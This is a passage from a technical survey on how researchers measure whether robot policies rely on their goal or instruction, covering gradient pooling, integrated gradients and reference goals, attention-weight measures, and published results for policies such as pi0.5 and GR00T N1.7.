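Suppose the goal has two numbers with attributions of 3 and 4, and the image has 100 features with attributions of 0.5 each. The goal's share depends almost entirely on how researchers pool these scores:

| Pooling rule | Goal | Image | Goal's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm (root of the sum of squares) | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 7 | 50 | 12% |
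| Maximum absolute value | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Mean absolute value | 3.5 | 0.5 | 88% |

Someone could use the same gradients to argue that the policy mostly ignores its goal or that it depends on little else, depending on how they pool them. Jain and colleagues chose the L2 norm because it includes every feature but reduces the effect of the many scores close to zero. They did not divide by the number of features, since they regard how many features a network devotes to each channel as part of its bias. They acknowledge that the choice of pooling affects the results and that embedding sizes make policies harder to compare.

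The L2 norm also depends on how many features the network uses to represent a channel. If each image feature is split into four, each with a quarter of the attribution, the image's L2 norm falls from 5 to 2.5. The goal's L2 share then rises from 50% to 67%, although the policy's behavior is unchanged. Its L1 share stays at 12%.

None of these rules keeps the signs. In a linear policy with goal attributions of 3 and −4, the L1 norm is 7, but the goal's total contribution to the action is the signed sum, −1. However, the signed sum can be zero when two parts of the goal cancel, even if the action is very sensitive to both.

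Pooling matters less when researchers compare the same measure across similar policies. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) does this in simulated tasks where the goal is itself a state. The state and goal therefore have the same units, so their raw gradients are easier to compare than those for an image and a sentence. The paper measures the goal's share of the L1 norm of all the gradients, averaged over 1,024 state-goal pairs at each distance.

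Zhou and colleagues studied relabeling, in which later states in a trajectory serve as goals. They prove that the information the goal provides about the next action, given the current state, can never increase as the goal is taken from further ahead. For example, a robot can move three cubes in up to six different orders and end with the same arrangement, so the final arrangement doesn't determine which cube to move first.

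The gradients followed the same pattern. Policies trained on more distant goals had a smaller goal share, even when they were given nearby goals. Replacing 25–75% of the training goals with unrelated states also reduced the share. This held for imitation and reinforcement learning, and for policies with and without flow matching.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to change the gradients directly by training policies to match the state gradients of another policy trained only on nearby goals. On a task with three cubes, success rose from 4% to 30%. The goal gradient also grew, even though the training had targeted only the state gradient. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that greater sensitivity to the goal caused the improvement, because the policies may have succeeded more often by learning to ignore irrelevant cubes.

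### Zero gradient when the goal matters

Zhou and colleagues stress that gradients measure only local sensitivity. Consider the policy

f(g) = 1 − ReLU(1 − g)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The action rises from 0 to 1 as g goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At g = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the action would be 0 without the goal. This is saturation, the same problem as with the earlier policy min(1, 2g).

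Averaging the gradient over noisy samples of g doesn't necessarily help. Suppose g ranges from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, or 10% of the range. Starting from g = 2, a sample would have to fall five standard deviations to reach the region below 1, where the gradient isn't zero, so 50 samples will almost certainly give an average of 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of samples fall below 1 and the average gradient is about 0.16, but half of the samples are above 2, outside the valid range. Averaging gradients along a path from a reference goal solves this problem more directly.

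A zero gradient can also be correct. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick up a cube and place it somewhere. Moving the target location shouldn't affect how the robot reaches for the cube. To tell a correct zero from saturation, researchers have to make a larger change to the goal and see whether the action changes.

### Large gradient when the goal doesn't matter

The opposite failure occurs when the action changes quickly with the goal but never by much. Take the policy

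f(s, g) = s + 0.01 sin(1000g)

The sine term stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so changing the goal can move the action by at most 0.02. Yet the derivative with respect to g is 10 cos(1000g), which is 10 at g = 0, while the derivative with respect to the state is 1. The goal's L1 share of the gradient at g = 0 is therefore 10/11, or 91%, even though the goal has little effect on the action.

Averaging over noise works in principle here because positive and negative slopes cancel, but it can take many more samples than usual. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the average of 50 gradients has a standard error of about 1, as large as the gradient for the state. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes around 5,000 samples. Researchers also have to average before taking absolute values, because the average absolute gradient is about 6.4 however many samples they use.

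The check from *Say the Same, Act Differently* detects this failure. Moving g by 0.01 in each direction from 0 gives a slope of about −0.5, far from 10. It doesn't detect saturation, because moving g from 1.99 to 2.01 leaves the saturated policy's action at exactly 1.

A policy's gradients at the states it visits depend partly on what the network would do with slightly different inputs, so its behavior on those states doesn't determine them. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) retrains a policy so that its gradient maps match maps made by perturbing the input, while a second training objective keeps its actions the same. Two policies can therefore choose nearly the same actions and still have quite different gradient maps.

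## Integrated gradients from a reference goal

Integrated gradients avoid the problem of saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference goal (often called the baseline) to the actual goal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the function to explain, such as an action score y. The actual input is x and the reference is x′. As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input. The integral is the average gradient for input i along this line, and the factor in front is the change in input i from the reference to its actual value.

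For the saturated policy f(g) = 1 − ReLU(1 − g) at g = 2, with a reference goal of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole action, whereas gradient times input gave 0.

### Completeness and the other axioms

The scores always sum to the difference in output between the actual input and the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. To derive it, let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the path. By the chain rule,

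h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. Integrating the left side gives h(1) − h(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Therefore

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof works for any reference, including a silly one, so completeness is no evidence that the reference makes sense.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with several other axioms:

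- If the input and the reference differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this on the saturated policy. Guided backpropagation, which gave Rosynski and colleagues their clearest maps, can fail it too.
- A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however differently their designers built them.
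- The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
- If exchanging two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the reference, they get equal scores.

The weighted-sum axiom lets researchers combine scores for different robot actions. Once they have scores for sideways motion and height, they can get the scores for y = (height − sideways motion) / 2 by subtracting the sideways-motion scores from the height scores and halving the result.

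Many other paths from x′ to x also satisfy completeness and the first four axioms. The straight line is the only single path that always satisfies the last axiom, but some methods that average over several paths, including Shapley values, also satisfy all of them. The axioms therefore don't determine a unique correct division.

### Computing the scores

A computer approximates the integral with a sum:

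1. Fix the observation and, for a flow-matching policy, the noise draw.
2. Choose a reference goal with the same shape as the actual goal. For an instruction, this means the same number of token embeddings.
3. Place m evenly spaced points on the line from the reference goal to the actual goal.
4. At each point, run the policy, compute y and backpropagate to the goal.
5. Average the gradients, multiply by the difference between the two goals, and add up the results within each token.
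6. Compare the sum of all the scores with the difference in y between the two goals, and increase m if they disagree.
7. Repeat with other noise draws and average the scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. In the saturated example, ten steps at g = 0.2, 0.4, ..., 2 give a score of 0.8, because only the first four points have a gradient of 1. A hundred steps give 0.98. Taking the gradient at the middle of each of the ten intervals, instead of at the end, gives exactly 1.

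π0.5 denoises in ten steps, so 100 integration steps take 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the action expert for each noise draw.

Researchers also have to decide how large an error is acceptable. For testing goal use, it is safer to compare the error with the difference between the two outputs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) suggests comparing it with the size of the output, but that is too lenient here. If the action is 1.0 and changing the goal shifts it by 0.04, an error of 0.05 is 5% of the action but exceeds the effect of the goal.

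### Choosing the reference goal

For text networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use a reference in which every word embedding is zero. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero represents a word with no importance, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the zero vector could lie close to a word with a specific meaning. It prefers the mask token, which some language models learn to treat as a stand-in for any word.

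*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the objection more general. Unless a model has learned a representation of missing information, removing an input takes the model outside its training data, and the change in output partly reflects extrapolation. Ordinary next-word training doesn't usually provide one. Some robot policies do learn one. Ai and colleagues randomly dropped parts of π0.7's prompt during training, so its training data includes inputs without those parts.

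An empty instruction can work like a request for a default task, so it doesn't reliably represent having no goal. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six robot policies, including π0.5 and two versions of GR00T N1.7, an empty instruction from 200 starting states in LIBERO-Goal. All six moved in every episode, and five of them completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

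Using an empty instruction as the reference can make the instruction look unimportant. Suppose y is 1 when the user requests the left cup, −1 for the right cup and 0.8 for an empty instruction, because the policy goes left by default. Measured from the empty instruction, the words requesting the left cup have a total score of only 0.2, while those requesting the right cup have a total of −1.8. Yet switching between the two requests changes y by 2. A researcher who tested only the left cup would wrongly conclude that the policy hardly uses its instruction.

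The way researchers remove the instruction also affects the success rate. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025), the π0 policy succeeded in 11% of 100 runs on LIBERO-Object with the text tokens masked out and in 28% with every token replaced by a space.

Training can give an empty instruction a clearer meaning. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 to hold still when the instruction was empty, neutral or random letters. The resulting policies never completed a task on such inputs, although some drifted. With a policy like this, the total score would measure the difference between acting and holding still. That difference includes everything involved in moving, so the score would remain a poor measure of how the policy chooses between two cups.

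The reference can also be an average goal. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists the mean of all the word embeddings as a possible reference for a language model, alongside zero, mask and padding. An average can work well for target coordinates, since the average of several positions is itself a position, even if nothing is there, but the average of many word embeddings generally doesn't correspond to a word.

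Researchers can instead average the scores over many real reference goals, a method called expected gradients. The scores then add up to y for the actual goal minus the average y over the reference goals. Using the average goal as the single reference can give a different total. If y = g² and the reference goals are +1 and −1, the average y is 1, but y at the average goal is 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that expected gradients need more samples to converge than a single reference.

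The last option is to use another valid goal as the reference, such as "put the ketchup in the basket" for "put the milk in the basket". Both ends of the path are then instructions that someone might give. Words shared by the two goals get a score of exactly zero because their embeddings don't change. That is correct for explaining the difference between the two requests, but it doesn't mean that "basket" has no effect on the action. The tokens also have to line up, because if one object's name is a token longer than the other's, every later word shifts by one position and the method compares unrelated words.

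### Points between two goals

Even when both ends of the path are valid instructions, the embeddings in between usually match no instruction. The policy wasn't trained on them, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real goals. The total attribution is unaffected because it depends only on the endpoints, but its division among words can be badly wrong.

Suppose a goal has two parts, u and v, that are always either 0 or 1 in training, and that

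y = u + 6u(1 − u)v

For every real goal, u(1 − u) is 0, so y equals u and changing v has no effect. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for v is 6α(1 − α), which averages 1, while the gradient for u averages 0. Integrated gradients therefore give v the entire score and u none, even though the policy's output for real goals depends only on u. The scores still sum to 1, so the completeness check doesn't detect the problem. Plotting y along the path would help, because y rises to about 1.6 before returning to 1.

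The example is contrived, but Li found that blends of two tasks can strongly affect a real policy. Li added a mixture of π0's internal activations for two familiar tasks and gradually shifted the weight from one task to the other during the episode. On 20 new tasks that combined familiar skills, success rose from 9% to 83%. The result doesn't show what π0 does halfway between two word embeddings, because Li blended internal activations and changed the mixture over time. But it does make it unwise to assume that a blend of two goals is neutral.

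*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path whose intermediate points lie close to the embeddings of real words. This should make individual embeddings more familiar to the network. But a sentence made of real words can still name an object that isn't in the scene or a task the robot was never trained on.

### The total equals the goal-swap effect

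Suppose the path starts at the old goal g and ends at the new goal g′, while the observation s and noise z stay fixed. Completeness then gives

Σ IGᵢ = y(s, g′, z) − y(s, g, z)

The right side, averaged over the noise draws, is exactly the goal-swap effect on y. If y measures progress in the required direction, the total is the transmission ratio ρ. Computing it takes only two forward passes per noise draw.

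Integrated gradients therefore only divide the effect among tokens or dimensions, and add no evidence about whether the action depends on the goal.

For a short instruction, this division may not be worth the computation. If the new instruction changes both the object and the destination, researchers can run the policy twice more, changing only one of them each time. These two passes show the effect of each change and whether the two interact. Integrated gradients might need a hundred forward and backward passes, and would include any interaction in the two scores without showing it separately. They are more useful for a goal image, where changing thousands of pixels one at a time would take too long.

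*Sequential Integrated Gradients* illustrates the same point for single words. It holds the rest of the sentence fixed and moves one word from the mask token to its actual embedding. By completeness, the scores within that word's embedding, before any rescaling, sum to the effect of unmasking the word, which two forward passes would also give.

### When the scene and the goal both suffice

The goal's total no longer equals the goal-swap effect when the reference also changes the scene. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), for example, explains the outputs of vision-language models using a reference that replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one. It sensibly leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, which keeps the formatting tokens out of the comparison. But the total measures the effect of removing the text and the image together, and the text's share can differ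 from the effect of removing the text alone.

The difference is greatest when the scene and the goal are redundant. Consider

f(g, s) = g + s − gs

Let g = 1 mean that the goal input requests the left cup, and s = 1 mean that the left cup is the familiar target in the scene. A value of 0 means that the cue is absent. The arm reaches left (f = 1) if either cue is present and does nothing (f = 0) if both are absent. Suppose both are present, so g = s = 1.

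The gradient with respect to the goal is 1 − s, which is 0 because s = 1. Integrated gradients from the reference (0, 0) follow the path g = s = α, where the gradient is 1 − α. This gradient averages 0.5 along the path, so the goal and the scene each get an attribution of 0.5. From the reference (0, 1), the scene stays at 1 and the gradient is 0 all along the path, so the goal gets an attribution of 0.

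| Measure | Goal's score | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0 | Would a slightly different goal change the action in this scene? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0 | Would removing the goal change the action in this scene? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | How much of the change from having neither cue to having both goes to the goal, if both increase together? |
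| Effect of removing the goal when s = 0 | 1 | Does the action depend on the goal when the scene gives no cue? |

All four numbers are correct. The 0.5 depends most on convention, because the goal would get 0 on a path that introduces the scene first and 1 on a path that introduces the goal first.

The 0.5 is also the easiest to misread, because the goal can get half the credit for an action that no instruction could have changed. If the user asks for the right cup (g = −1) in the same scene, f is still 1 and the arm reaches left. With no cue from the scene, the same request makes f = −1 and the arm reaches right. To test whether a policy follows its goal in a particular scene, researchers should hold that scene fixed and use another goal as the reference.

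### Integrated gradients on trained policies

In *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras*, Dunion and Albrecht (2024) trained policies for a simulated robot arm on images from several cameras, so that the policies would still work with only one. One encoder extracts features visible in every camera view, and another extracts features specific to each camera. To check this separation, they computed integrated gradients from a black image to the camera image on two tasks, one of which was reaching a target position. The shared encoder's maps highlighted the goal position in both tasks, and the other encoder's maps highlighted details such as the edge of the table. They took these maps to show that the encoders had separated the features as intended. They also took the shared encoder's higher scores to mean that the trained policy focuses more on the shared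 features.

The maps are weaker evidence that the action depends on the goal. A black image removes the goal, the robot and the rest of the scene at once, like the reference (0, 0) in the example. Dunion and Albrecht also squared the scores over noisy copies of the image, added up absolute values and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1, so the values in the maps no longer sum to a difference in the action. They warn, citing an impossibility theorem, that such attribution methods can do no better than guessing at how a model behaves. The policies' success is better evidence, because the target position changed at random between episodes.

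*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The researchers used a corrupted version of the input embeddings as the reference and the average log-probability of the policy's original output as the score. At 200 decision points, they marked the image regions that a person would consider important. Between 42% and 52% of the highest-ranked 1% of pixels fell inside these regions, depending on the policy. A method that perturbs the input and measures the change in the robot's path did better, with 48% to 66%. For the highest-ranked half of the pixels, the two methods were about equal.

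Makowski and colleagues suggest that gradients may fade as they pass back through such a large network. However, their test measures agreement with human judgment, and an accurate attribution method should disagree with people if the policy relies on the wrong landmarks. They also report these figures only for images, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well integrated gradients work for the instruction.

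*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) used a second real observation as the reference instead of a blank one. The researchers turned game-playing policies into finite-state machines and used integrated gradients to find which parts of the screen led an agent to take one branch instead of another. In Pong, the two observations were almost identical, and differed because the ball starts in a slightly different place in even and odd rounds. Yet the maps highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for a decision.

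Danesh and colleagues then removed all but one of the branches, and the agent still scored the maximum of 21. In all seven Atari games they studied, a fixed sequence of actions did as well as the original policy. This was possible because the games were deterministic. Two simpler control tasks with random starting states did need some decisions. The attribution in Pong may well have identified what the branch depended on, but the choice of branch had no effect on the score.

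## Attention weights on goal tokens

A transformer computes attention weights on every forward pass, so recording them requires no gradients, no reference goal and almost no extra computation. Researchers add up the weights from the action tokens to the instruction tokens and treat the sum as a measure of goal use. The sum depends heavily on which weights they include, and it doesn't reflect what the tokens contain.

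### What one attention head computes

An attention head starts by scoring every position that a token can read. Each score is the scaled dot product of a query vector from the reading position i and a key vector from the other position j. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

α_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_k exp(score_ik)

The head multiplies each position's value vector v_j by its weight, adds up the results, and applies a matrix W_O, the output projection:

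output_i = Σ_j α_ij · (v_j W_O)

The network adds this output to the vector at position i, along with the outputs of the layer's other heads.

Suppose an action token can attend to three tokens, with scores of 3 for a marker at the start of the sequence, 2 for an instruction word and 1 for an image patch. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights depend only on the queries and keys. They determine how much of each value vector the head takes, but not the vector's contents or magnitude.

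### Averaging over layers, heads and action tokens

The attention mass on the goal is the sum of the weights on the goal tokens, averaged over the action tokens, heads and layers. Each of these averages can hide differences among the individual tokens, heads or layers.

Layers that can't attend to the instruction lower the average. If GR00T N1.7's action module puts 20% of its attention on the instruction at each of the eight layers that can attend to it, the average over all 32 layers is 5%. A layer that can attend only to language raises the average, because its weights on language sum to 100% whether or not the instruction affects the action.

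A network may also read its goal with only a few heads. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for such heads in a 64-layer language model that writes code. They copied head outputs from a run on one task into a run on another in a different programming language, and learned which small set of heads transferred the task. The set had 122 heads, about 7% of those in layers 20 and above. If 7% of heads put half their attention on the goal and the others put 1%, the average across heads is only 4.4%.

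Measuring only those heads can also mislead, because their attention to the goal can fall while the model continues to follow it through other heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still carry out its next step most of the time. Its performance dropped sharply only when they did the same to a broader set of 250.

The choice of action tokens matters because a robot often discards most of the actions it generates. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of π0.5 that generates 50 actions at a time on RoboCasa but executes only the first five before planning again. An average over all 50 action tokens mostly describes movements that the robot never makes. The other 45 tokens can still matter because the first five can read from them, but researchers should check whether averaging over only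 the executed ones gives a different result.

A token can attract attention because of its position, regardless of its content. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the first and last action tokens together received 5.4% of the attention among action tokens, compared with 4.0% under an even spread. At the first layer, the excess disappeared when they removed the position encoding. When they gave the two end positions to tokens from the middle, the excess moved to those tokens. The instruction comes just before the action tokens in π0.5's sequence, so part of the attention it receives could also be due to its position. Measuring attention to an unrelated sentence of the same length would help estimate how much.

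### Tokens that absorb attention

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Many transformers put it on a token that contributes little, known as an attention sink. In π0.5, Zheng and colleagues identify the start-of-sequence token as the sink, with high attention mass and a small value vector.

Researchers often leave such tokens out and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the three-token example, this raises the instruction's share from 24% to 73%. If the start token's score then rises from 3 to 4, the instruction's raw weight drops to 11%, but its rescaled share is still 73%. The rescaled share shows that the balance between instruction and image hasn't changed, but not that the head now takes less than half as much from the instruction as before, so it helps to report both numbers.

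Leaving out the start token is safest when that token can't contain the goal. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, point out that under standard causal masking, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the start token contains no information about the input. In π0.5, the tokens before the actions attend to one another in both directions, so the start token could contain part of the instruction. Swapping the instruction and checking whether the start token's value vector changes would show whether it does.

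A sink can also affect behavior. When Zheng and colleagues set the value of π0.5's start token to zero, success rose by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another.

### Total attention and attention per token

An image usually takes up many more tokens than an instruction. Suppose the action tokens put 10% of their attention on 20 instruction tokens and 90% on 512 image tokens. In total, the image gets nine times as much attention as the instruction. But each instruction token gets 0.5% on average and each image token gets 0.176%, so an instruction token gets about 2.8 times as much as an image token.

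*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) divides a block's share of attention by its share of the tokens. Here the instruction has 10% of the attention and 20/532, or 3.8%, of the tokens, so the ratio is 2.7. A ratio above 1 means the block receives more attention than it would if attention were spread evenly across the tokens.

Total mass better measures how much of a head's output could come from the instruction. The per-token rate is better for comparing instructions of different lengths, but adding ten polite words that receive no attention cuts it by a third, even if the attention on "ketchup" doesn't change.

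### Weighting attention by the values

A token with a large attention weight can contribute less to a head's output than one with a small weight if its projected value vector is much shorter. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a goal token whose projected value, v_j W_O, has a norm (length) of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on an image token whose projected value has a norm of 5. The goal token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the image token one of length 0.5. The goal token's share by weight is 90%, but its norm-weighted share is 0.09/0.59, or about 15%.

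Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this length, ‖α_ij · (v_j W_O)‖, instead of the weight alone. They tested it on BERT, an early transformer for text. Separator tokens and punctuation received large weights but generally contributed little. For separators, the weight and the length of the projected value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so shorter vectors tended to offset larger weights. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although word frequency barely correlated with the attention weights. In "pick up the ketchup", measuring length would therefore probably give "the" less credit than the weights do.

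Norms still don't measure direction. Suppose the instruction contributes (0, 1), the image contributes (3, 0), and the next layer uses only the second coordinate. The instruction's norm-weighted share is 25%, even though everything the next layer uses comes from the instruction.

Zheng and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind between norms and behavior. The first and last action tokens contributed about 1.5 times as much to the attention output as the average action token, but preventing the network from reading them changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing the directions of their value vectors with those from another observation, while keeping the lengths, lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points. The same replacement on two other action tokens near the start of the chunk lowered it by 25 to 28 points. Part of the gap may arise because the robot executed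 both of those other actions but never executes the last one.

### Goals that arrive through image tokens

When an instruction reaches the action through image tokens, attention mass attributes the instruction's influence to the image. Some designs depend on this route. For example, *FoMoVLA* (2026) places the instruction before the image so that the image tokens can attend to it.

Conversely, the instruction gets the credit for any visual information that its tokens have picked up.

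Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace these indirect routes:

1. Average each layer's weights over its heads to get one matrix A, whose rows are the reading positions.
2. Replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, because each position also keeps its own vector when the head outputs are added to it.
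3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together, with the last layer on the left.

The action token's row in the product estimates how much it draws from each input token.

Take a network with two layers. In the first, image tokens put 40% of their attention on the instruction and 60% on themselves, while the instruction and action tokens read only themselves. In the second, the action token puts 10% on the instruction and 90% on the image. Step 2 changes the first-layer weights of an image token to 20% instruction and 80% image, and the second-layer weights of the action token to 5% instruction, 45% image and 50% itself. The rollout scores are then

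instruction: 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14
image: 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36

Leaving out the action token's own 50%, the instruction's share is 28%, compared with 10% by direct attention.

Rollout is only a partial answer because it ignores the value vectors and the feedforward layers, and it cannot represent contributions that cancel. It can also give implausible results in deep networks. If each of π0.5's 18 layers mixed the instruction into the image tokens at the same 20% rate, rollout would treat those tokens as 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or 98%, instruction, even though they still have to represent where the cup is.

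### The "Attention is not Explanation" dispute

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights don't reliably explain a network's output. They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying text and answering questions. The weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. With the rest of the network fixed, they could often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. They argued that if two such sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be *the* explanation.

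Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each example, although the trained network would never produce those weights itself. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one possible.

Their experiments addressed both points. They first retrained the networks with uniform attention and found that performance on some datasets barely changed. Attention had done little on those datasets, so they were poor tests of whether it explains anything. On the others, they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, which was harder than altering the weights one example at a time. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simple word-by-word classifier. The original weights helped it more than the imitating networks'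 weights did, so the original weights had captured something about which words mattered.

The reply seems right that attention can be informative, but Jain and Wallace's argument remains a serious problem for measuring goal use. In their recurrent networks, each position contained information from neighboring words, so attention could shift between positions with little loss of information. A VLA's image tokens can similarly contain information from the instruction. If an image token and an instruction token both have a projected value of (1, 0), any division of attention between them gives the same output. The action can therefore be the same whether the instruction's share is 10% or 90%.

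### Instruction shares in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

Jiang and colleagues used a norm-based measure in *Encoded but Not in Control* to ask why policies went for the original object after the instruction named another. For action token i and source token j, they add up the weighted, projected values over all layers and heads, and then compare lengths:

e_ij = Σ_layers Σ_heads α_ij · (v_j W_O)

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_j′ ‖e_ij′‖

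The instruction's share is the sum of s_ij over the instruction tokens, aggregated over the action tokens. The table compares this share with how often each policy approached the newly named object in separate tests.

| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction share, LIBERO | 25.6–27.9% | 18.5–23.4% |
| Instruction share, RoboTwin 2.0 | about 1.7% | about 12% |
| Instruction share, real robots | 9.7% | 13.5% |
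| Approached the newly named object, LIBERO-Object | 13.0% | 1.3% |
| Approached the newly named object, real robots | 10.8% | 4.2% |

Approaching the object didn't always lead to success. π0.5 completed the new task in 11.5% of LIBERO-Object trials and 5.8% of real-robot trials. GR00T N1.7 completed it in 0.5% and 3.3%. Two policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, did no better, approaching the newly named object in 0.5% and 1.8% of LIBERO-Object trials.

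Jiang and colleagues conclude that instruction tokens contribute weakly to the action. Their shares are smaller than those of the dominant visual or robot-state inputs, but it is hard to tell how large a share would count as a strong contribution. On real robots, GR00T N1.7 had the higher instruction share, but π0.5 followed the new instruction more often.

Their own tests with unrelated sentences are a better comparison. The shares in this table are for π0.5 with normal instructions, and the range covers all four LIBERO suites.

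| Tasks | Instruction share | Success, normal instruction | Success, unrelated sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Long | 25.6–27.9% | 92.4% | 78.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 25.6–27.9% | 98.8% | 66.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 25.6–27.9% | 98.2% | 64.9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 25.6–27.9% | 98.0% | 11.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | about 1.7% | 72.8% | 48.9% |

π0.5 needs its instruction far more on LIBERO-Goal than on the other three LIBERO suites, yet the instruction's share there is within about two percentage points of its share on the others. An unrelated sentence also cut success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin, although the share was roughly 15 times as large on LIBERO. The share therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much the policy needs its instruction.

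Several features of the formula may contribute to this. It adds vectors across layers before measuring their length, so a contribution of (1, 0) in one layer and (−1, 0) in another counts as zero, even if the layers in between used the first. Across tokens, it adds lengths instead, so a hundred image tokens whose contributions mostly cancel still get a large combined share. The formula also omits the gates that π0.5 applies to each layer's attention output, which Zheng and colleagues include in their measure. RoboTwin has three camera views and LIBERO has two, but the extra view adds far too few image tokens to explain a fifteenfold difference.

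The instruction tokens may also supply information about the scene. Jiang and colleagues broke down these tokens' activations in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 into 12 components, before and after fine-tuning. From the second layer onward, fine-tuning increased the share of each component that only the scene could explain and reduced the share that only the named object could explain.

In one π0.5 example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the tokens naming the object still attended to the tomato sauce in the image, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce both times. The attention pattern fits the robot's behavior, but this is a single example, and Jiang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that attention caused the failure.

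### Attention and the level of detail in an instruction

*Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether attention to language changes with how detailed the instructions are. Its benchmark has 20 simulated household tasks, with instructions divided into fine, medium and coarse. They range from single steps, such as moving toward the sink, to broad aims, such as reducing the number of plates outside the cabinet.

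Policies did well when trained and tested on fine instructions, worse with medium ones, and better again with coarse ones. Huang and colleagues suspected that policies trained on coarse instructions had learned to rely on vision, since a broad aim is easier to guess from the scene. In support of this, removing the instruction lowered success by 36.3 percentage points for policies trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 for those trained on coarse ones.

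They then looked for the same shift in attention. They excluded the start and end tokens, summed the weights from action tokens to each region of the input, averaged over heads and samples, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. They did this for three ways of producing actions and counted how many of the 32 layers showed the expected change in attention between medium and coarse instructions.

| How the policy produces actions | Less attention to language | More attention to vision |
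| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion | 23 layers | 24 layers |
| One token at a time | 4 layers | 21 layers |
| All at once | 9 layers | 5 layers |

Only the diffusion policies clearly fit the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues describe a similar but weaker pattern in the policies that produce one token at a time, yet attention to language fell in only four of those policies' layers. If each layer were an independent coin toss, so few decreases would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Their one-sided test can only detect changes in the expected direction, so it can't show that this result is evidence against the hypothesis. However, layers of one network aren't independent, so none of these probabilities is very reliable.

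Instruction length further complicates the comparison. Coarse instructions averaged 33.6 words and medium ones 38.6, so coarse instructions would receive less total attention even if it were spread evenly across tokens. Reporting attention per token would have helped. Huang and colleagues treat the attention results only as supplementary evidence, which seems right, and the removal test supports their explanation much better.

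### Attention to the task in language-model agents

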